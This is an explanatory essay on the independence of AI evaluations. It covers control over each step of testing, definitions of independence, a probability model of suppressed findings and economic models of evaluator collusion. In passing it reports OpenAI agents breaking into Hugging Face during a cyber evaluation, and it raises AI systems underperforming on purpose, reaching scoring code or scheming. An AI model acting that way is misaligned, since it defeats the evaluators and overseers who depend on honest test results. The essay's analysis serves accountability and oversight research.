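# What physical and organisational separation makes an AI evaluation independent

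## Who takes part in an AI evaluation and what each party controls

An AI evaluation is a test or set of tests of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold up. In some evaluations, testers give the system a fixed list of questions and count the correct answers. In others, specialists spend days trying to get the system to help with something such as a cyberattack, a practice called red-teaming. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a system and with which protections. Governments, customers and insurers are also interested in them.

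Companies that build AI systems do much of this testing themselves. They know their systems best, but they also lose money when a test delays a release. A small field of outside evaluators has also developed, but being outside a company does not by itself make an evaluator independent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies largely dictate evaluation, including what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. This claim fits some stages of an evaluation better than others.

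### The parties

The developer is the company that builds the AI system under test, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The evaluator is the person or body that tests the system or reviews the developer's safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small group of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. It also describes a few government evaluators, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

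Compute providers and funders supply these two parties. A compute provider owns the data centres or cloud service on which others train, run or test models. A funder pays for the evaluator's work, and may be a foundation, a government or the developer itself. The roles overlap in practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve African evaluation projects, including Uhura, a set of test questions from Masakhane, a community of African language researchers. Masakhane used Uhura to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free usage credits from OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore both a developer under test and a funder of the test. Adan and colleagues treat such credits as weaker support than a foundation grant, because a provider can withdraw credits at its discretion, while a grant stays with the evaluator for the funded period.

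Governments appear in two roles. They run evaluations, and they write the laws that may one day oblige developers to submit to them.

The AI system itself also belongs on the list. Unlike a water sample in a laboratory, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, can act on its surroundings. In July 2026, according to METR's investigation the following month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system could also perform badly on purpose, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems become more capable.

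### First, second and third parties

Product testers have long classified tests by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. In a second-party evaluation, a customer or someone acting for the customer tests it. In a third-party evaluation, an organisation that is neither the developer nor a customer tests it.

Writers on AI often use "third-party" and "independent" together, but the words mean different things. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls "independent, third-party evaluation" a cornerstone of AI accountability. A firm that a developer hires to test a model is a third party by the definition above, but it may not be independent. It helps to separate the question of who ran the test from the question of whether anyone pressured them.

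Where rules on AI evaluation exist, they mostly provide for self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and assessment by an independent third party in 30. Some provisions offer a choice between the two.

### Forms of access

What an evaluator can find out depends heavily on the access the developer gives. With API access, the evaluator sends inputs to a model on the developer's servers and reads the outputs. A version without safety training, often called "helpful-only", answers dangerous requests that the public version would refuse, so the evaluator can see what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. With employee-like access, the evaluator can also use internal documents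 and tools and talk to staff, usually in the developer's offices.

Researchers also distinguish black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (some view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (full access to those workings, including the ability to train the model further). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say black-box access may include the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", whereas Brundage and colleagues count this as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also separate access to the model from information about the model and from time, both of which a developer can also limit.

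### From informal pilots to work inside the companies

Outside testing of the most advanced models began informally. TIME reported that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she felt a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and founded what became METR. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, the group tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before their release. These tests were pilots, and ARC Evals said it had no formal auditing role. It also had no standing right to see the next model. The British government started building its own testing team in November 2023, and within about a year the team had run several tests of unreleased models.

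Pre-deployment tests through an API then became common. Brundage and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, the evaluators with the most access had been given API-level access for testing, some non-public documentation, the model's chain of thought, helpful-only versions and one staff interview. They seldom got access more than a few weeks before launch, and most other evaluators saw only what an ordinary customer sees. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, so it checked the company's reasoning as well as its models. Evaluators began working inside the companies in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding evaluators with "employee-like" privileges.

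### One evaluation in seven steps

Outside evaluators often test unreleased models on the developer's servers. In such an evaluation, the evaluator and the developer have to choose the question, obtain the model, run the test, score it, interpret the scores, publish, and act on the finding. At each step, some party other than the evaluator may be able to block, alter or observe the work. Observation can do harm because a developer that has seen the test questions can train its next model on them.

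A developer can often decide whether outsiders test its models at all. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework provides for third-party tests of dangerous capabilities only if OpenAI deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. Government evaluators have more freedom to choose what they test. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute picked its own priorities by potential for harm, including chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and systems that act autonomously. It still needed the companies' models to pursue them.

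*Obtaining the model.* The developer decides which version the evaluator gets, which safeguards are switched on, and how long access lasts. The AI Security Institute estimated that automated tests take a few days, a standard round with some manual work one to two weeks, and the deepest round, with full expert red-teaming, several weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for the deepest round. People also disagree about when access should begin. Some evaluators want it during training, and in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave the reason that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

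While running the test, the evaluator depends on machines that somebody else operates. Brundage and colleagues list four problems this causes: tight limits on the number of queries, faults that show up only after hours of testing, updates in the middle of an evaluation that invalidate earlier results, and providers that swap in a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. All of these can happen without bad faith, and the evaluator has limited means of detecting them. The developer may also be able to record every question. Companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data, which is why the AI Security Institute wanted guarantees against logging.

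*Scoring.* Human experts grade some answers. For much of the rest, evaluators use another AI model with a marking scheme, which the AI Security Institute checks against scores from human experts. Whoever builds the marking scheme has considerable influence that is easy to overlook. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the reports, however, the exercise's lead ran those tasks, and its instruments were also used to score them. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues, who traced the division of work, point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the instruments, but they do not claim that this division caused the errors.

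*Interpreting the scores.* If a model gives no useful answer to a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing. In its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI wants reports to say whether a test concerned what a model can do, how robust its safeguards are, or how it compares with other models, and to give evidence that the result is valid. An evaluator with access only to the public version may be unable to supply that evidence, so a decision made at the second step can affect interpretation at the fifth. Even a well-run test gives only a lower bound on the harm a system could do, since a better tester might have got more out of it. The developer can also dispute an interpretation using internal results that the evaluator may never see.

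Evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and Brundage and colleagues found that regulators and the public rarely see the terms on publication. Some developers mention outside testers in their release documents without naming them, as Google DeepMind often does. Readers of these documents cannot tell whether anyone softened or left out a finding. One of the OpenAI principles that Constantin reported is that assessors should allow time for problems to be fixed before publication. This is sensible where a report would reveal an unfixed weakness, but it also gives the developer some say over the date.

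The evaluator usually has no power over what is done about a finding. The developer can add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. Evaluations can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which the developers chose to address before release. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

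### The control map

The control map below lists, for each step, the parties other than the evaluator that can usually block, alter or observe it. It describes the common case, which is a voluntary test of an unreleased model on servers the developer owns or rents. A different contract or a legal duty would change the entries.

| Step | Who can block it | Who can alter it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
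| Choose the question | Developer; funder | Developer; funder; government, where it sets the priorities | Developer; funder |
| Obtain the model | Developer | Developer, through the version, the documents and the time it grants | Developer |
| Run the test | Developer; compute provider | Developer; compute provider; the AI system | Developer, through its logs; compute provider, in part; the AI system |
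| Score it | Supplier of the grading model, if there is one | The AI system, if it underperforms on purpose or reaches the scoring code | Supplier of the grading model; developer, if it sees the scored answers |
| Interpret the scores | Usually nobody | Developer, by giving or withholding context | Developer, if it sees drafts |
| Publish | Developer, where the contract allows | Developer, through edits, removals and delay | Developer beforehand; everyone afterwards |
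| Act on the finding | Developer | Developer; government, where it has legal powers | Developer; outsiders only in part |

The developer appears in every row, which supports much of what Kalkar and colleagues say. It has the least control over scoring and interpretation, because it usually cannot block them and an evaluator with its own methods and grading tools can do most of the work without involving the developer.

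The African projects offer weak evidence that control of those steps does not fully make up for dependence elsewhere. Where local teams designed the evaluation but relied on outsiders for computing, funding or model access, Adan and colleagues never rated their independence above "partial". The only two projects rated "high" were Sunbird AI in Uganda, which had a foundation grant, and the South African SAfriSenti team, which worked mostly on its institution's hardware. There are only twelve cases, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat a test, so part of the link between resources and independence is true by definition.

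### What developers say outside assessments are for

How much of an evaluation the evaluator needs to control depends on what the evaluation is for. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, identifies three functions of outside assessments in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

The first function is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's own evaluation by rerunning some tests, reviewing the method, or checking the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. For instance, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, the assessor might repeat the tests behind that claim. The second function, robustness, means testing the same safety claims with methods the assessor chooses. The Forum's examples are METR's tasks for measuring autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's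 techniques for detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The third function is supplementation, in which outsiders contribute expertise or extra labour to the developer's internal work, as when a biologist designs a test that the company's staff could not.

The evaluator's control differs greatly between these jobs. In confirmation work, the assessor takes on the developer's question and usually its method, and can do honest and competent work without asking whether the question was the right one. The Forum concedes a related limit, that a review of methods alone will miss errors that arise only when someone runs the test. In robustness work, the evaluator chooses the method and controls most of the scoring and interpretation. Supplementation produces evaluations for internal use, so there may be nothing to publish. In all three, the developer still decides when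 to call someone in and how deep their work goes. The Forum also allows that sufficiently separate internal staff could do some of the robustness work, which would make it a first-party evaluation.

Kalkar and colleagues object that evaluation on the companies' terms serves a narrow purpose centred on the developer. The AI Security Institute lists wider purposes, including preparing governments for AI's possible effects on people and society. The Forum's account is probably a fair description of what developers want from outsiders. OpenAI describes its own third-party work under three similar headings: independent evaluations of major risks, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model and report their observations to the company. A statement that third parties assessed a model could refer to any of these, which makes it hard for the public to know what was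 done.

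## What independence means and how much it adds to a finding

An evaluator is independent of a particular party, at a particular step of the work and over a particular period. For example, when METR (2026) summarised its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it stated that the agreement was unpaid and that it had drafted the summary itself, but that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR signed off. The evidence also came mainly from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access. It was therefore independent of Anthropic's money, and probably of Anthropic's views when it scored those few tests, but much less independent in its evidence and wording.

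### Independent of whom, at which step and for how long

Parties besides the developer also have a stake in an evaluation's result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial or political influence, which would include influence from a rival company, an investor, or a government that wants its national industry to do well. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer may still depend on one of these parties.

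The step matters because influence at one step does not imply influence at the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies could therefore keep non-public facts out of the public report, but METR chose the wording. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could also edit the wording. Similarly, an evaluator can fully control a test's design but have no control over the machines that run it.

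An evaluator's ties to a developer can also be past or prospective. The evaluator may have worked for the developer last year, hope to work there next year, or want an invitation to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Any such period is somewhat arbitrary, but without one an evaluator could resign from a company and assess it as an independent party days later.

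### Fact, appearance and three things that are neither

Independence in fact means that no party with a stake in the result influenced the evaluator's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such influence. Researchers make the same distinction about conflicts of interest. A report by the Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026) defines a conflict in research as another source of influence that competes with objective reporting and evaluation. An actual conflict affects the researcher, while a perceived conflict is one that observers believe exists. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, covers both in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which deals with funding and relationships that could affect its findings or appear to affect them.

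Independence is separate from competence and access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as different requirements, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A university philosopher with no ties to the industry might be fully independent but unable to run a cyberattack test. Kalkar and colleagues point out that fully external evaluators have had serious problems with money, capacity and information, so their distance from developers has not by itself produced good tests. The Frontier Model Forum uses the phrase "methodological independence" for a benefit of outside assessment, but the phrase describes the test, not the people who run it.

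Neutrality is the easiest of these to confuse with independence. A neutral evaluator has no strong prior opinion about what is being tested. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, relied on effective altruist money as they grew and are deeply intertwined with the AI industry.

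These two complaints imply opposite biases. People who already believe that AI is very dangerous might report problems too readily, while people with friends and former colleagues in the industry might be too reluctant to report them. One organisation could have both biases, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Three definitions

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. It generally requires the evaluator to have adequate access and resources, decide for itself how to analyse the results, and be open about how it worked. For independence specifically, the developer of the system under test must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators record their answers in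 a checklist.

This lets a reader go through the answers one by one. It also means that many ties are acceptable as long as the evaluator discloses them, and that the checklist catches only what its questions cover. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the question on employment covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. He notes that one evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". Adan and colleagues applied the standard to African projects and to joint exercises between governments, and found that it fitted some of them imperfectly because its drafters had in mind third parties testing a developer's system.

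METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a test of whether a reasonable outsider would doubt METR's impartiality. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. American securities rules for financial auditors contain a similar test, based on a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts. This kind of test can cover talks about a job that a fixed question misses. But people disagree about what is reasonable, and METR applies the test to itself. The test also relies on disclosure, because the outsider has to know about the tie.

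ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for bodies that inspect products, installations and processes, looks at the structure of the organisation instead. Its 2012 edition requires impartiality of every inspection body and then distinguishes three types by their degree of independence:

- A Type A body is independent of the parties involved. It does not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, and it has no link through ownership, shared directors or contracts to an organisation that does, if the link could affect the result.
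- A Type B body is a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that does some of these things, and it inspects only for that organisation.
- A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation, but it may inspect for outsiders and needs less separation. Safeguards inside the organisation have to keep inspection apart from the other work.

Under this scheme, a developer's internal testing team could at best be Type B, while a government institute or a non-profit such as METR would aim for Type A. The scheme fits AI evaluators only roughly. A Type A body should not use the items it inspects, but METR uses free tokens from AI companies (in effect, prepaid use of their models) in its research and engineering. The drafters presumably had in mind cases like a firm inspecting the cranes it operates, and it is unclear how the rule applies to an evaluator that does some of its daily work with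 the product under test.

ISO's approach is right to treat some inspection by insiders as useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for Type A. But the approach is little help in judging an individual evaluation, because a structurally separate body could still sign a contract that lets the developer edit its report. A checklist like AEF-1's is more likely to reveal such a contract. AEF-1 is probably the most useful of the three for a reader with a single report, and the outsider test is a good supplement for ties that no checklist covers.

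### What a clean report is worth

Basic probability gives a rough estimate of how much more confident a reader should be after a good evaluation result. Let *d* be the chance that an evaluator finds a problem that exists. Let *c* be the suppression probability, the chance that a problem the evaluator found is left out of the report or softened in it. For simplicity, assume that a sound system always gets a clean report.

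A flawed system can then get a clean report in two ways. Either the evaluator misses the problem, with probability 1 - *d*, or the evaluator finds it and the report conceals it, with probability *dc*. Together these make 1 - *d*(1 - *c*). A sound system gets a clean report with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, a clean report therefore multiplies the odds that the system is sound by

1 / (1 - *d*(1 - *c*)).

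To see what this means, imagine 100 sound systems and 100 flawed ones, so that the odds before any evaluation are even.

| Chance of finding a problem (*d*) | Suppression probability (*c*) | Flawed systems with a clean report | Odds multiplied by | Clean reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 20 of 100 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 40 of 100 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 of 100 | about 1.7 | 63% |
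| 0.8 | 1 | 100 of 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60 of 100 | about 1.7 | 63% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. Suppressing a quarter of a good evaluator's findings doubles the number of flawed systems that pass, which halves the value of its clean report. If the evaluator suppresses every finding, its skill has no effect on which systems pass.

Suppression also limits what better testing can achieve. As *d* approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 1/*c*. If *c* is 0.25, an evaluator that finds every problem multiplies the odds by only 4, while an honest evaluator that misses one problem in five multiplies them by 5. Independence therefore matters more as evaluators get better at finding problems.

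### Closeness against distance

The bottom row of the table describes a distant evaluator, with no ties to the developer but also little access, that finds only 40% of problems. Its clean report is worth about 1.7. A close evaluator that finds 80% of problems does better as long as its suppression probability is below 0.5. In general, the two break even when the suppression probability equals one minus the ratio of the distant evaluator's detection chance to the close one's. If the distant evaluator could find 60% of problems, the close one would lose its advantage at a suppression probability of 0.25.

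This is a reasonable argument for accepting some closeness, as long as closeness does raise *d*. Anthropic gives such a reason for embedding evaluators, because it wants their understanding of its systems to be closer to its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had removed anything important, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The suppression probability could still have been zero, since METR's conclusions were its own. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not check the one METR chose.

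Some forms of closeness to a developer don't reduce an evaluator's independence. Access to documents and systems, unlike money, friendship or the hope of a job, can make an evaluator less dependent on the developer when it interprets results. An evaluator with little access has to take the company's word for a lot. Brundage and colleagues reflect this in their four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

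Developers usually control access, so an evaluator may soften a report to keep it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the evaluator and developer agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict access when the evaluator starts to follow up a worrying finding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report and for protection against retaliation. These measures should lower *c* without lowering *d*. They do less to stop an evaluator from softening a report to win the next review, which the developer may still be free to offer to someone else. Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical, and see the growing habit of calling independent verifiers "embedded" assessors as an early sign of capture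 by industry.

### What the formula leaves out

Readers cannot observe *c*. Even Adan and colleagues, who study these arrangements, had to judge access and independence from public signs because the contracts were confidential. Readers therefore have to estimate *c* by averaging over its possible values. If *c* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, its average is 0.25 and the clean report is worth 2.5, rather than 3.3, the average of the two multipliers. Doubt about an evaluator's independence therefore makes a report worth less to readers even when the evaluator is honest. When a tie is hidden, readers make the opposite error and treat a report as worth 5 when it is worth much less.

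Using one value of *c* for all findings is also unrealistic. A developer has much more reason to contest a fault that would delay a release than a minor one, so suppression may be worst for the most important findings.

A clean report is also weaker evidence if the developer can choose which evaluator's report to publish. Suppose a developer hires two honest evaluators, each with *d* = 0.8, who miss problems independently of each other. If both must publish, a flawed system gets two clean reports only 4% of the time, and a pair of clean reports multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 25. If the developer may publish whichever report it likes, a flawed system can show one clean report 36% of the time, and the multiplier falls to about 2.8, even though neither evaluator has suppressed anything. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies shopping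 for favourable auditors in this way.

Finally, sound systems sometimes get bad reports. Let *f* be the chance that an evaluator reports a problem when it has found no real one. With no suppression, *f* does not change the value of a clean report, because it makes clean reports rarer in the same proportion for sound and flawed systems. But a higher *f* makes a bad report much weaker evidence. With *d* = 0.8, a bad report multiplies the odds that the system is flawed by about 8 if *f* is 0.1, and by only 2.2 if *f* is 0.4.

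### A rival developer as evaluator

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviours such as flattering users, cooperating with misuse and trying to undermine human oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models did well when instructions from different sources conflicted, but did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting prompts designed to get around their safety rules. In one test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

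OpenAI and Anthropic were both competent, and neither controlled the other. They would therefore meet AEF-1's condition on control, which concerns only the developer under test. The Forum's later letter is stricter and says that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by any frontier AI company, which would exclude a rival's testing team. The reasonable outsider would surely object too, because the two companies compete for the same customers.

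A rival has little to gain by hiding a competitor's faults, so *c* in the formula should be low and a clean result should be worth a good deal. It has something to gain by exaggerating them, so *f* may be high and a bad result should be discounted. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 went against its commercial interest, so it is more convincing than its criticism of GPT-4o. The criticism might be entirely correct, but a reader would want someone else to repeat the test, which was at least partly possible because the models were public.

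Two features of the exchange complicate this. Each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, so both had a reason to soften their criticism. Each also used tests it had developed in-house, which might favour its own models. Cross-evaluation is a useful source of skilled criticism, but it would be unwise to treat it as a substitute for evaluation by someone with no product to sell.

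### An honest evaluator whom outsiders have no reason to trust

In the opposite case, an evaluator suppresses nothing but cannot show it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Both objections are serious, but the staff shortage concerns competence, and more distance from Anthropic would not fix it.

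None of this is evidence that METR has concealed a finding. If it never has and never would, and it finds 80% of problems, its clean reports are worth 5. But a stranger who knows about the social ties and puts *c* at 0.5 would be right, given what they know, to value those reports at 1.7. Anthropic may still get the full benefit, because it hears the findings directly and can fix the problems, while the public gets about as much as it would from the distant evaluator who finds half as many problems.

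A record of unwelcome findings should help show that an evaluator is independent. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, described conduct by OpenAI's agents that the company had no reason to advertise. A bad report from a supposedly friendly evaluator is also fairly convincing, since someone inclined to protect the company would probably have dropped a doubtful finding. But the record contains only the findings that were published, so it can show that *c* is below 1 but not that it is near 0. Terms that the reader can inspect, such as a statement of who could edit the report and what they removed, are better evidence. A test that strangers can repeat is the best evidence, although they need the developer's permission to repeat it on an unreleased model.

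## How evaluators and developers come to collude

An evaluator may hide a problem because it benefits from staying silent, or because it has come to see the problem the way the developer does. Economists have mostly studied the first case and psychologists the second, and the remedies for the two only partly overlap.

### A principal, a supervisor and an agent

Economic work on collusion largely starts from Jean Tirole's 1986 paper "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies", which models three parties. The principal wants a job done but cannot see how hard it is or how much effort goes into it. The agent does the job and knows both. The supervisor watches the agent for the principal and sometimes gets proof of what the agent knows.

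Suppose the principal owns a factory, the agent is a worker and the supervisor is a foreman. If the job is easy, the worker wants the owner to think it is hard, because the owner will then expect less for the same pay. The foreman cannot forge proof, and can only show the owner real proof or pretend to have seen nothing. If the foreman has proof that the job is easy, the worker may pay the foreman to keep quiet about it.

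In Tirole's solution, the owner prevents such deals by paying the foreman at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. The threat of collusion therefore costs the owner money even when nobody colludes.

In an AI evaluation, the principal is the public, or a regulator acting for it, the supervisor is the evaluator, and the agent is the developer. The proof might be a transcript in which a model helps with a cyberattack.

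Tirole's model fits AI evaluation poorly in two respects. First, his principal writes the contracts of both the supervisor and the agent, whereas the public usually has no contract with an AI evaluator. The developer usually sets the terms instead, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so the agent in effect writes the supervisor's contract. Second, much of what evaluators produce is judgement, such as a conclusion that the overall risk is low, which can be wrong in either direction. An evaluator paid more for bad news might start to exaggerate, so its reward should depend on accuracy.

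### When silence pays

Suppose an evaluator has found a problem, and let *B* be the developer's gain if nobody else hears of it. The developer cannot pass all of *B* to the evaluator, because secret payments are risky and favours such as free computing may be worth less to the evaluator than they cost the developer. If *k* is the share that can reach the evaluator, the evaluator can get at most *kB* for its silence.

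By staying silent, the evaluator gives up *R*, the reward for reporting. It also takes a chance *p* that the concealment comes to light, which would cost it *F*. Silence is therefore worth at most *kB* - *pF* to the evaluator, and reporting is worth *R*. A deal pays when

*kB* > *R* + *pF*.

This assumes that the evaluator cares only about average gains and losses. One can treat an evaluator with a conscience as having a larger *R*.

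*R* can also be negative. If reporting is normally worth *r*, but the developer responds to criticism with probability *q* by withdrawing future work worth *V*, then *R* is *r* - *qV*. If *qV* is larger than *r* + *pF*, the evaluator does better by staying silent even when *k* is zero and nobody has offered the evaluator anything, so banning payments to evaluators would not remove this incentive. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

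Separating money and staff mainly lowers *k*. If an evaluator may not take fees, shares, jobs or free computing from a developer, the developer has few ways to transfer anything of value to it. If somebody else assigns the evaluators, the developer also cannot promise the next contract. Funding that continues after a critical report raises *R*. A second evaluator, whistleblower protection and logs that the developer cannot delete all raise *p*. A licence that the evaluator could lose raises *F*, although a small non-profit's limited resources restrict how high *F* can go.

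Here is an example with invented numbers. A fault would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. About 4% of that could reach the evaluator as extra contracts and free computing, so *kB* is $2 million. Reporting the fault is worth $0.3 million to the evaluator in reputation. The chance of exposure is 10%, and exposure would cost the evaluator $5 million.

| Arrangement | *kB* ($ million) | *R* + *pF* ($ million) | Does silence pay? |
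|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| *k* falls to 2% | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| *F* doubles to $10 million | 2.0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| *k* falls to 2% and *F* doubles | 1.0 | 1.3 | No |
| *k* falls to 1% | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |
| *p* rises to 40% | 2.0 | 2.3 | No |
| *k* falls to 1%, but the fault would cost $250 million | 2.5 | 0.8 | Yes |

Neither halving *k* nor doubling *F* prevents collusion alone, but doing both does. The last row is more worrying, because an arrangement that is good enough for a minor fault fails for a serious one. Tirole's remedy of outbidding the agent would be very expensive against a developer with billions of dollars at stake. Closing the channels and raising the chance of exposure is probably cheaper. A higher *p* also lowers *B*, since the developer suffers too if the concealment comes out.

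### Paying a supervisor not to look

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor, before any finding exists, to stop monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore such deals where supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

The deepest tests of an AI system take experts several weeks. An evaluator could instead agree to a narrow scope or a few days of access and still write a report in which every sentence is true. This lowers *d*, the chance of finding a problem, and leaves the suppression probability *c* at zero. The value of a clean report depends only on the product *d*(1 - *c*), so readers lose as much as they would from suppression that lowered the product by the same amount. The collusion is also less likely to be exposed, because there is no hidden finding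 to discover.

Dividing oversight among several evaluators may help. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who pursue their own interests, and shows that splitting tasks among several of them can reduce their freedom to do harm and make collusion easier to prevent. By analogy, one body could test a model's cyberattack skills while a second reviewed the developer's safety argument. A developer with something to hide might have to win over both. However, neither body would see all the evidence, and some problems may be visible only to someone who sees all of it.

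*The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator who may identify with the industry, and a public hearing where advocacy groups can try to change the rule the regulator proposes. The equivalent for AI would be to let outside researchers challenge an evaluation before it becomes final, which is hard while most of the evidence is confidential.

### Influence without a bargain

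*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that unconscious bias is far more common than deliberate corruption, in which an evaluator knows of a problem and is paid to keep quiet about it. The paper is about financial auditing and was written after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts. The paper reviews experiments in which people with a stake in a conclusion concentrate on the evidence for it, examine the evidence against it more harshly, and sincerely believe they are being fair. Professional auditors are prone to this too.

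Auditors can come under pressure to favour a client without anyone making them an offer. Companies choose their auditors and are more likely to switch after a critical report. Auditors hope for jobs with their clients. Audit firms also sold other services, which by 1999 brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue. An AI evaluator that hopes for another invitation is in a similar position, and METR has acknowledged that working relationships shaped one of its reports.

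Moore and colleagues also suggest how a decent auditor might come to cover for a client. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the two are working together to hide what they did earlier. This is a hypothesis about cases like Andersen's, not a record of what happened there. The same could happen with successive AI models, since an evaluator that accepted a weak safety argument for one model would find it awkward to reject the same argument for the next.

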